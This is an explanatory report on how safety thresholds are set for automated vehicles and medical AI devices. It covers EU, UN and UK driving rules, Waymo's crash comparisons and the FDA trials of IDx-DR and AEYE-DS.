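EU law offers makers of driverless vehicles a starting figure for total accepted risk, but does not oblige them to use it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems for vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. Point 7.1.1 of its Annex II requires the maker to define the acceptance criteria. The maker then derives validation targets from these criteria to evaluate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safety measures. Validation targets are testable quantities, such as a number of failure-free hours. The maker must take account of accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art, where available.

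A footnote gives an "indicative" criterion of 10^-7 fatalities per hour of operation for bringing such systems to market, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. A manufacturer may use another metric or method if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The European Commission defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This amounts to GAMAB with human driving as the existing system.

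*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but did not change Annex II, so point 7.1.1 and its footnote still apply. The amendment's main purpose was to allow automated valet parking in unlimited numbers. For that use, at speeds up to 30 km/h, the system must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in the vehicle's path, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests.

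The footnote's 10^-7 covers deaths from every cause, while aviation's 10^-9, which is a hundred times smaller, applies to a single failure condition. Aviation's 10^-7 for all systems together is therefore a closer comparison. The units still differ, because the aviation figure is for accidents, any of which may kill hundreds of people, and the footnote's is for deaths.

The expected number of deaths also depends on how many hours the whole fleet runs. Under the EU's small-series scheme, makers can register up to 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type per year. If each ran for 3,000 hours a year at a rate of exactly 10^-7 deaths per hour, there would be about one death every two years. A fleet of 150,000 would have 45 deaths a year at the same rate and hours per vehicle.

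### From the vehicle to the pedestrian detector

A total for the whole vehicle does not tell engineers how well the component that detects pedestrians must work. To find out, they have to divide it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a maker accepts 10^-7 deaths per hour and assigns 10% of this to pedestrians whom the system fails to detect. An encounter, meaning a situation in which the vehicle will hit a pedestrian unless it detects them, occurs 0.1 times per hour, or once in ten hours. One miss in ten is fatal. Then:

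permitted miss rate = (10^-7 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 encounters per hour × 0.1 deaths per miss) = 10^-6 per encounter

The system may miss at most one pedestrian per million encounters. Whether testing could confirm such a rate is a separate problem. The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions used to derive it.

| Change to the assumptions | Permitted misses |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 encounters |
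| One encounter per hour, as on a busy street | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Half of all misses fatal, as at higher speed | 1 in 5,000,000 |
| Both of these | 1 in 50,000,000 |
| Half of the total risk assigned to missed pedestrians | 1 in 200,000 |

A detector that is good enough for a quiet business park may be far from good enough for a city centre. The required performance also depends on how the vehicle drives. If it slows down near a school, it has fewer dangerous encounters and each missed detection is less likely to kill. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) criticises the usual automotive method for treating exposure to danger as given when an automated vehicle partly chooses it.

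Developers often measure the share of individual images, rather than encounters, in which the detector finds the pedestrian. Suppose the camera takes ten images during an encounter and one detection is enough to make the vehicle brake. If errors in different images were independent, the detector could miss the pedestrian in a quarter of all images and still meet a limit of one miss per million encounters, because 0.25^10 is about 10^-6. If it always found a given pedestrian in either all ten images or none, it could miss only one image in a million. The required per-image accuracy therefore ranges from 75% to 99.9999%, depending on how strongly the errors are correlated.

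A detector can also score highly per image while consistently missing one kind of pedestrian. If one pedestrian in 10,000 is lying on the road and the detector never finds such people, it can score 99.99% and still miss a hundred times as many pedestrians as permitted.

Errors in successive images are correlated for Pai's airport sign detector too. His allocation passes a requirement down through a real system, starting from aviation's limit of 10^-3 per flight hour for a minor failure. An earlier team's fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure, allowed 4 × 10^-4 per flight for missed signs. This was halved, mainly because an aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, to give the 2 in 10,000 that the sign detector has to meet. Under Pai's six-in-twelve rule, a miss rate of 12.4% per image would use up the whole allowance, so he set the requirement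 at 10%. The earlier team had used a different probability distribution and a rule of five detections, and allowed 19%.

The requirement for a pedestrian detector should remain defined per encounter, with a thousand images of one person crossing the road counted as one encounter.

### Dividing risk by severity

The calculation so far counts only deaths, but a vehicle that rarely kills may still injure many people. Warg and colleagues, from a Swedish research institute and several vehicle companies, propose a "quantitative risk norm" that sets a separate limit for each degree of harm.

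Warg and colleagues want it to replace the hazard analysis in ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars. In that analysis, engineers list possible malfunctions and the driving situations in which they could occur. They rate each combination by the severity of the harm, the exposure to the situation and the ability of the people involved to avoid an accident. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, the most demanding. Warg and colleagues argue that for a vehicle that drives itself, the list of situations is virtually endless and nobody can show that it is complete.

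Their norm starts from the outcome instead. The maker first defines classes of harm and sets a maximum frequency for each. It then sorts all conceivable incidents into types, such as "collision with a pedestrian at under 10 km/h", so that every incident belongs to exactly one type. Each type gets its own maximum frequency, and for every class of harm the contributions must add up to less than the limit:

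f(1) × s(1) + f(2) × s(2) + … < limit for that class

Here f(1) is the frequency of the first type of incident and s(1) is the share of such incidents that cause this class of harm. The following example uses invented limits for harm to pedestrians and invented shares for fast collisions. The shares for slow collisions are illustrative figures from Warg and colleagues.

| Class of harm | Limit per hour | Share of slow collisions (under 10 km/h) | Share of fast collisions (10 to 70 km/h) |
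|---|---|---|---|
| Light injury | 10^-6 | 70% | 30% |
| Moderate injury | 10^-7 | 30% | 60% |
| Death | 10^-8 | 0% | 10% |

The limit for deaths allows at most 10^-7 fast collisions per hour. At that rate, fast collisions account for 60% of the moderate injuries allowed. The remaining 40% permits 1.3 × 10^-7 slow collisions per hour, because three in ten of them cause a moderate injury. A maker that halved the rate of fast collisions could allow 2.3 × 10^-7 slow ones per hour. The limit for light injuries does not restrict either rate further, since the two types together reach only an eighth of it. A maker that considered only deaths would have set no limit on slow collisions.

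The classes can include events less severe than injury. Warg and colleagues include near misses, such as a vehicle coming within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h. The norm also sets one budget for all causes, whether a chip fails, a program contains a mistake or a camera cannot see in fog. Under ISO 26262, by contrast, a level A requirement can in theory pass down to thousands of software elements, each then rated A, without anyone having to add up their contributions.

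The collision types are complete in the sense that every collision belongs to one by definition, but a maker still has to study the situations that lead to each type to find out how often it will occur. Warg and colleagues accept this and leave that study to a later stage, when engineers design the vehicle to meet the limits. They do not specify the limits themselves.

### Objections to risk budgets

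Warg and colleagues expect some readers to object to any explicit budget, because it amounts to permission to kill and injure a stated number of people per hour of operation. They answer that existing standards already imply such numbers. That seems right. A maker that refuses to name a figure still releases a vehicle with some rate of fatal accidents, and that rate is harder to challenge when it is unstated.

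The numbers can look more exact than they are. In the pedestrian example, the total, the number of encounters and the chance of death are all estimates. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the permitted miss rate could be wrong by a factor of 27. Aviation regulators can accept rough figures partly because their rule that no single failure may be catastrophic does not depend on them. If road vehicles had to meet the same rule, a car that relied on one network to detect pedestrians would break it, however low the network's estimated miss rate.

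A different objection is that nothing in the arithmetic explains why missed pedestrians should get 10% of the total risk and not 50%. Engineers can defend an arbitrary split as a working arrangement, because only the sum affects overall safety and they can move allowance from one hazard to another. This defence is fair when both hazards threaten the same people, as two failures on one aircraft do, but much weaker when the move shifts risk from passengers, who chose to ride, to pedestrians, who did not. Warg and colleagues add that even a low total of deaths would hardly be acceptable if children were the only victims because they are harder to avoid. The European Commission forbids vehicles to weigh people by personal characteristics when some risk to life is unavoidable, or to give people outside the vehicle lower priority than those inside. But point 7.1.1 has no rule for dividing the total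 among groups of road users.

Fraunhofer objects that the usual targets are too lax. A rate of 10^-9 deaths per hour looks tiny for a single driver. But if a maker installs a driver assistance system in 100,000 cars and each driver uses it for 1,000 hours, the fleet accumulates 100 million hours. The expected number of deaths is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is about 10%. With a million cars, the chance is 63%. According to the article, mature safety-critical systems in cars do better than such targets imply, but it gives no figures from their record.

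It therefore proposes a target of "effectively no fleet incidents" (ENFLI), a failure rate so low that nobody expects a critical event anywhere in the fleet over the product's lifetime. This resembles aviation's verbal description of a catastrophic failure. The method preferably counts violations of safety requirements instead of accidents and weights them by how critical they are. In the simplest version, a violation at level D counts as one, and a violation at each lower level counts a tenth as much as one at the level above. The weights typically rest on expert judgement, so the complaint about invented precision still applies.

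Tying the target to fleet size also has the odd consequence that ten makers with 10,000 cars each would face a target ten times looser than one maker with 100,000, although the people on the road would face the same number of cars. The argument is strongest for an assistance system, whose malfunctions add to the risks that a driver already creates, whereas a driverless vehicle replaces a driver who would also have caused some deaths. If regulators required that no deaths be expected across the fleet, they could keep out a vehicle that would have halved the number of deaths.

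## Deriving a threshold from human driving

The European Commission's indicative limit of 10^-7 deaths per hour is based on accident data for vehicles with human drivers, so it is already an indirect comparison with human driving. Many authorities make the comparison directly and require an automated vehicle to be at least as safe as a human driver. Whether a vehicle passes can then depend on whether "a human driver" means the average of everyone on the road, someone who drives competently and carefully, or a mathematical model with a stated reaction time and braking force.

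### Average drivers and careful drivers

A vehicle has a "positive risk balance" if it causes no more harm than human drivers would in the same conditions, and ideally less. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) trace the idea to a German ethics commission, which held in its 2017 report that a state could not justify licensing automated systems unless they were expected to reduce harm compared with human driving. The comparison is usually with average human driving, so the human figure includes harm caused by drunk, tired and distracted drivers.

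Leaving impaired and distracted drivers out of the human baseline makes the threshold stricter. Suppose, with invented figures, that they do 10% of all driving and have half of all crashes. Everyone else then has the other half over 90% of the distance, so their crash rate is 0.56 times the average. A vehicle that crashes 30% less often than average, at 0.7 times the average rate, would have a positive risk balance but still crash more often than those other drivers.

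A positive risk balance also does not specify how large the improvement should be. Koopman and Widen mention a report that popularised the idea that a 10% improvement is enough to justify deployment. They also cite a study which found that people might tolerate vehicles four or five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses both the average driver and the careful driver as benchmarks. It requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims. The safety of authorised vehicles should be "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and British roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The transport secretary must have particular regard to the statement when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally.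 According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers.

The government published a draft statement in June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises committee correspondence, gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full regulatory framework. The Act would allow a standard above the careful and competent driver, but the draft sets the standard at "equivalent" to that driver. The department argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that adopting one would delay deployment and go beyond international rules. Those rules now include UN Regulation No. 185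 on automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The draft contains no crash rate. The Department for Transport considered requiring a stated percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected the idea for practical reasons. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results, and police collision records are unreliable in some regions. Crash figures also become available only after vehicles are on the road, but the transport secretary has to decide before then.

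The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as responding to hazards proactively and adapting to the weather. Two British agencies have adapted driving examiners' framework to assess automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter comparison, with a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The department reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers. This may not follow. An examiner who has watched a person drive for an hour can guess how that person will cope elsewhere, because people's abilities tend to be correlated and examiners know how people fail. A learned component may drive faultlessly for an hour and then misread something no person would find difficult.

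### A driver written as numbers

UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, goes further and describes a driver numerically. Annex 3 contains two models of a "competent and careful" driver for judging which crashes a person could have prevented. The tester runs the automated system and a model through the same simulated situation. If the model avoids the crash, the system should avoid it too.

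One situation is the cut-in, where a slower car in the next lane moves in front of the automated vehicle. Whether the driver can avoid a crash depends on the time to collision, which is the distance between the vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.

| Step | Value in the model |
|---|---|
| The driver notices the other car when it strays from the centre of its lane by more than | 0.375 m |
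| Time to perceive the risk | 0.4 s |
| Further delay before braking | 0.75 s |
| The driver then brakes only if the time to collision is under | 2 s |
| Full braking | 7.6 m/s² |
| Time from first braking to full braking | 0.6 s |

The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts the paths of both vehicles and brakes in proportion to the danger. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² when a situation calls only for caution and at up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent.

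Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested whether these models drive like competent and careful people. They took 38 near-crashes from a large American study that had filmed volunteers' everyday driving, and reconstructed the movements of both vehicles. They removed the human driver's braking and let each model respond instead. Without any response, 24 of the 38 near-crashes would have ended in a crash.

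The simpler model braked in 34 events, later than the human driver in 27 of them, with a median delay of half a second across the 34. It crashed in three events, although no human driver had crashed in any of the 38. In those three events the other car was moving sideways quickly, and the model's reaction time is the same however sudden the manoeuvre. The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed. It braked earlier than the human driver in 28 events, by more than two seconds in five of them, and it once braked for a car two lanes away.

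A driver model that reacts too slowly sets the threshold too low, because it classes some avoidable crashes as unavoidable and a poor automated system can then pass. A model that brakes at every small sideways movement may avoid crashes that no real driver could. The threshold is then too high, since the system has to drive better than the competent and careful driver the model is supposed to represent.

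The test is somewhat unfair to the models, because the sample includes only events in which the human driver avoided a crash. Olleja and colleagues think this matters little, since only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. They also excluded events to which driver distraction contributed. On the other hand, two thirds of the drivers were under 35, so the group was probably no more careful than average. A model that crashes where these drivers did not is hard to defend as a benchmark for careful driving, even on a sample of 38. The regulation gives no source for the simpler model's values, although a Japanese industry document explains some of them.

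### What braking can achieve

A regulator can also leave the human driver out and ask what a machine's sensors and brakes can do. The European Commission does this for cut-ins in Regulation 2022/1426, the approval rules for driverless vehicles. The vehicle must avoid a collision if, when the other road user has moved more than 30 cm into its lane, the time to collision is greater than

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

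Here v is the closing speed, in metres per second. The maximum braking, β, is 6 m/s² for most vehicles. The vehicle has ρ = 0.1 seconds to start braking and then τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full braking.

Each term is a time. While the vehicle brakes at β, the closing speed falls from v to zero in v/β seconds. Its average is v/2, so the gap shrinks by v²/(2β) metres. At the original closing speed, the gap would shrink by that much in v/(2β) seconds. The vehicle has not started to brake during ρ, so all of ρ counts. During τ the braking rises steadily from zero to full force, which has about the same effect as not braking for half of τ.

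At a closing speed of 10 km/h, or 2.78 m/s, the formula gives 2.78/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.48 seconds. At 60 km/h, or 16.67 m/s, it gives 16.67/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. Both results match the table in the regulation. The duty applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

The value of β is partly a choice about whom to protect. For a vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers, the regulation assumes gentle braking of 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in, which raises the limit at 60 km/h to 3.63 seconds. When the danger is to a pedestrian or cyclist, it assumes 6 m/s² even with passengers standing, so the Commission evidently accepts that passengers may fall if this saves someone outside the vehicle.

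The machine's total delay before full braking takes effect, ρ + τ/2, is 0.25 seconds. For the simpler driver model in Regulation 157, the same sum is 0.4 + 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.45 seconds. The braking rule is still not always stricter, because the modelled driver starts reacting when the other car strays from the centre of its own lane, whereas the rule counts the delay only from when the car is already 30 cm across the line. The following comparison gives the shortest time to collision, at the moment of the cut-in, from which a crash is still avoidable. It assumes a closing speed of 60 km/h, lanes 3.5 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide and no braking before the cut-in.

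| Sideways speed of the other car | Modelled driver can avoid a crash from | Braking rule requires avoidance above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.00 s | 1.64 s |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.77 s | 1.64 s |
| 1.5 m/s | 2.03 s | 1.64 s |

The braking rule requires more than the modelled human could manage when the other car swerves, but it permits crashes that the human would have anticipated and avoided when the car drifts across slowly. A limit based on braking alone does not account for anticipation, which is a large part of careful driving. The Commission requires anticipatory behaviour elsewhere in the regulation but sets no numerical threshold for it.

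The two approaches can work together. Regulation 157, as reproduced by the legal research service Lexploria, sets specific conditions that define which cut-ins the system must handle, and uses the competent and careful driver as the standard for situations that the rules do not specify.

### Comparing fleets with people

None of these tests measures how often vehicles crash in service. The largest published comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its vehicles had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

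| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The crash counts are derived from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming that crashes happen independently and that the human rate is known exactly, so they account only for chance variation. An earlier peer-reviewed analysis by Waymo's researchers used the same methods over 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

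These results are strong evidence of a positive risk balance for injuries on these streets. They are weaker evidence that the system matches a careful and competent driver. In simulations, Waymo compares its system with a model driver who is unimpaired and watching the conflict, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. British and UN rules therefore compare systems with a driver whose crash rate is unknown. Still, attentive drivers would match Waymo's rate of injury crashes only if they crashed about a fifth as often as the average driver.

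People often don't report crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report even minor contact to the federal road safety agency. The agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction is based on a national estimate, and the true figure may differ from city to city. Under-reporting cannot explain the result, because the reductions in airbag deployments and serious injuries are just as large, and Waymo makes no such correction for those.

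Official statistics often count crashes, but a fleet operator counts how many of its own vehicles crashed. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the lower figure would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

In Waymo's comparison, the injury crash rate for human drivers is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a benchmark from the wrong city could be off by a factor of three. Waymo uses local data, excludes motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. The result applies only to the taxis' operating domain. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the vehicles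 travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

A new automated taxi has better safety equipment than the average car. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that is 10% safer than average only because every vehicle has automatic emergency braking, while its computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. They call this a "risk subsidy". One way to check for it is to compare the fleet with recent human-driven cars. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021, so newer equipment accounts for little of the difference.

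Koopman and Widen put the American average at about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have caused 3.7 deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, and a fleet twice as safe would have caused 1.8. Two deaths would be unsurprising in either case, so Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries instead of reporting them separately. A system that caused few injuries, but an unusually high share of fatal ones, could look good on this combined measure for a long time.

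Waymo also pools data from all versions of its software, so the version now on the road may be better or worse than the average. Before each release, the company uses a safety case to judge whether the vehicles are safe enough, and it does not treat these figures as proof that they are.

### Who bears the remaining risk

Average safety can improve while some people face more harm. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives the example of a country where nobody dies inside a robotaxi but pedestrian deaths triple. With American figures, pedestrian deaths would rise from about 7,500 a year to about 22,500, while total road deaths would fall from about 40,000 to little more than half that. The vehicles would have a large positive risk balance, but they would eliminate the danger to passengers by tripling it for pedestrians, many of whom could not afford the taxis.

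Koopman calls such concentrations "risk hot spots". They can involve a vulnerable group or a recurring fault, such as driving into flood water or running red lights. Some barely appear in crash statistics. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may cause a death without touching anyone, and Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which a Waymo vehicle hit something or was hit.

Unlike a human driver's lapse, which affects one car, a faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic lights can also affect hundreds of automated cars at once. Koopman and Widen point out that forecasts from past crash rates usually assume that failures are independent. The intervals in the table above rest on the same assumption, so they don't account for the risk of a faulty update in the future.

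Waymo's record does not show the shift of harm towards pedestrians that Koopman fears. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% below the human benchmark, and those that injured cyclists were 86% below. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those in the human benchmark. No group in these figures is worse off, but the figures do not break victims down by age or disability.

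Koopman's remedy is to set several thresholds and require a vehicle to meet all of them. One would be a positive risk balance. Others would forbid driving for which a person would lose their licence, or any substantial increase in risk to an identifiable group of road users. The British draft includes a mild version of this idea, a principle that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group".

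The usual reply is that delay also leads to deaths. A study by the research organisation RAND, cited by Waymo, modelled several futures and found that releasing vehicles only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. As an invented example, suppose automated vehicles could take over a tenth of driving in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year. If they were 10% safer than people, they would prevent 400 deaths a year, so a five-year delay would result in 2,000 more deaths. If the delay produced vehicles that were 90% safer, they would prevent 3,600 deaths a year and quickly offset those deaths. But if the early vehicles would have improved just as fast while in service, the delay would have had no benefit.

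The dispute therefore depends partly on whether vehicles improve faster on the road or off it. It also depends on whether it is acceptable to put today's road users at risk for the benefit of later ones, which Koopman and Widen consider ethically controversial. The argument from delay also assumes that the vehicles are already safer on average, which nobody can confirm for deaths at the time of release.

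The argument is strong against anyone who demands perfection or a hundredfold improvement. It is much weaker against a requirement to fix an identified fault, such as passing stopped school buses, if the repair takes weeks. Koopman agrees that a vehicle that meets every threshold should not be held back for further improvement. But if a vehicle would save 1,000 passengers a year and kill 100 more pedestrians, and nobody knew how to correct this, his rule would keep it off the road, and 900 more people would die each year than if it were allowed. Supporters of the rule have to hold that the larger number of passengers does not override the claim of those 100 pedestrians.

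## Thresholds for medical AI: performance goals and earlier devices

In the United States, the threshold for a medical device usually comes from one of two sources. The first is a performance goal, a fixed number that the device must beat, used in place of a control group. The maker normally agrees on this number with the FDA before the trial starts. The second is the performance of an earlier device already on the market, which becomes the benchmark when the maker has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it.

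Most AI devices take the equivalence route, known as 510(k). Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, counted 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024, of which 877 had come through 510(k). Another 22 had used the De Novo route, for new kinds of device with no equivalent on the market, and only two had gone through premarket approval, the most demanding route. The maker of an "equivalent" device may still run a trial against a performance goal, so the two sources of thresholds can combine.

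For most diagnostic devices, the main trial measures accuracy against a reference standard. According to FDA guidance, researchers in these trials do not use the device's output to treat anyone. The agency encourages makers to discuss the trial design with it beforehand.

### The IDx-DR trial

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. It had no equivalent on the market, so it went through the De Novo route, and its maker, IDx, had to test it in a trial against fixed performance goals. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes that trial.

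The IDx-DR trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care practices who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for IDx-DR after four hours of training. A certified photographer then took wider, stereoscopic pictures with a different camera, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these by majority vote. The program had to detect "more than mild" disease, which included swelling at the centre of the retina.

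Eight people did not complete the procedures, 40 had no complete grading from Wisconsin, and IDx-DR could not get good enough images from another 33. Of the remaining 819 people, 198 had the disease, and IDx-DR found 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the 621 who did not have it.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Value the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Value assumed when planning the trial | 85% | 82.5% |
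| Observed result | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Lower bound for the observed result | 81.1% | 86.5% |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system "exceeded all pre-specified superiority endpoints", which they give as 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Their main estimates are 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. These differ slightly from the observed results because they come from a statistical model. Partway through the trial, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases, and the model corrects the specificity for this.

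### What the system had to beat

The statistical methods at the end of the paper describe the threshold differently. The data had to rule out two null hypotheses of disappointing performance, that IDx-DR finds fewer than 75% of cases (sensitivity) and that it clears fewer than 77.5% of healthy people (specificity). This required the lower bound of a one-sided 97.5% confidence interval to lie above each value. The bounds were 81.1% for sensitivity and 86.5% for specificity, so the trial succeeded on both.

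The 85% and 82.5% figures were the alternative hypotheses, meaning the performance that planners assume when they calculate how many patients a trial needs for a good chance of success. Abràmoff and colleagues say these values reflected the expected enrolment and "pre-specified regulatory requirements", but do not explain how the values were chosen. The FDA itself called them "performance thresholds" in its decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces online as *IDx-DR*.

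The FDA may therefore have wanted the estimates of sensitivity and specificity to exceed 85% and 82.5%, and they did. But an estimate above 85% is much weaker evidence than a lower bound above 85%. If the true sensitivity were exactly 85%, the device would still detect 173 or more of 198 cases in about one trial in five. The trial is good evidence that the sensitivity is above about 80%, but it does not establish that it is above 85%. The lower bound for specificity also exceeds 82.5%, so the distinction does not matter there.

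The choice of null hypothesis strongly affected how hard the trial was to pass. With 198 cases, IDx-DR needed to find about 161, or 81%, to rule out a sensitivity of 75%. To rule out 85%, it would have needed to find about 179, or 90%, and it would have failed.

Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading scale. These results would be a reasonable argument for a minimum of 75%, which is just above the best of them, but the researchers don't present them as its source. No ophthalmologist examined the patients in this trial for comparison, so it does not show that IDx-DR is better than an ophthalmologist.

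### Safeguards and remaining gaps

IDx paid for the trial. Abràmoff was a director and shareholder of the company, and Lavin, who analysed the data, had received consulting fees from it. The trial had strong protections against bias, which these financial ties made necessary. The developers locked the system before the first patient enrolled, so nobody could adjust the cut-off to suit the results. An outside firm maintained the system, held it in escrow with the images and results, and barred IDx from all three until the data were final. The Wisconsin readers and the statisticians were masked, meaning they could not see IDx-DR's outputs. Nobody analysed the results partway through, which removed the temptation to stop the trial when they looked favourable.

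Missing data could also have biased the results, so Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated them as if IDx-DR had been wrong about all 40 ungraded patients. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower confidence limit of 76.7%, still above 75%.

Testing in ordinary clinics also made the result more realistic. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to less skilled photography and partly to a reference standard based on pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina. A maker who quoted only the laboratory figure would have led clinics to expect 30 missed cases per 1,000 patients with the disease, instead of about 130.

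The safeguards made the measurement more reliable, but they could not make the threshold more demanding. The trial measured whether IDx-DR agreed with expert graders, not whether patients kept their sight. The FDA inferred the benefit to sight from the value of early treatment. Like the researchers in Lodi, it accepted the missed cases because a later screening can catch them. IDx-DR also offers little protection against other eye diseases. It did not flag 6 of the 11 people whose optic nerve showed a possible sign of glaucoma, and the FDA required a warning that it does not screen for that disease.

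The FDA's decision created a new class of device and a set of rules for all later retinal screening programs. Makers must measure sensitivity and specificity, report confidence intervals and test the device under realistic conditions. The rules set no minimum for any of these measures, so the 85% and 75% figures applied only to one trial.

### Later devices and versions

AEYE-DS, a rival program, received clearance in 2022 as substantially equivalent to IDx-DR, but its maker still ran a new trial, with performance goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. The company's summary, as reproduced by Innolitics, does not explain where these goals came from. In the FDA's summary for IDx-DR, which uses a slightly different calculation from the published paper, the lower limits of that system's results are 81.9% for sensitivity and 86.9% for specificity. These round up to the AEYE-DS goals,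 which suggests, but does not prove, that the goals were taken from them.

If so, the threshold rose considerably, since IDx-DR's lower bounds only had to exceed 75% and 77.5%. IDx-DR would have narrowly missed both of the new goals. AEYE-DS found 53 of 57 cases, or 93%, with a lower bound of 83.3%. If it had missed one more case, the bound would have dropped to about 81% and the device would have failed.

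That result used one photograph per eye. With two per eye, the lower bound for specificity was 85.2%, below the 87% goal. The company argued that this would only cause some unnecessary referrals, and that sensitivity was even higher in this mode. The FDA cleared the device, and its instructions permit both modes. The argument is medically reasonable, but the clearance means that the specificity goal was negotiable after the results were known.

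IDx-DR has also changed. A 2021 clearance covered modifications that "do not affect clinical performance", according to the filing quoted by Innolitics. In 2022 the company, by then called Digital Diagnostics, obtained clearance for version 2.3, which had a new component for judging image quality. The company ran both versions on the 850 usable sets of images from the original trial, and Innolitics reproduces the results.

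| | Version 2.0 | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who got a result | 819 of 850 (96.4%) | 809 of 850 (95.2%) |
| Sensitivity among people who got a result | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 171 of 195 (87.7%) |
| Sensitivity if a missing result counts as an error | 173 of 203 (85.2%) | 171 of 203 (84.2%) |

Version 2.3 looks slightly better than its predecessor when the calculation leaves out people without a result, and slightly worse when it counts them as errors. Both differences are far too small to show a real change. The comparison is a little unfair to the new version, because the staff in 2017 had retaken photographs until the old version accepted them. The filing gives no minimum that version 2.3 had to reach and no limit on how much worse than its predecessor it could be. The FDA evidently judged the results close enough. Small losses might add up over many such updates. A newer option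 is to get planned changes approved in advance.

### A benchmark borrowed for another task

Researchers have applied the IDx-DR figures well outside eye disease. Basu, Patel and colleagues (*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, 2026) tested whether AI tools could detect dangerous situations in text messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians read each of 2,000 messages and judged that 165 described a hazard, such as a cardiac or mental health emergency.

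Basu and colleagues decided in advance that a tool fit to work without a physician should reach at least 80% on both sensitivity and specificity. They describe this benchmark as "anchored" to the IDx-DR trial, whose endpoints they cite as 85% and 82.5%. The 80% figure matches neither the null value nor the alternative value in that trial, and they do not explain why they chose it.

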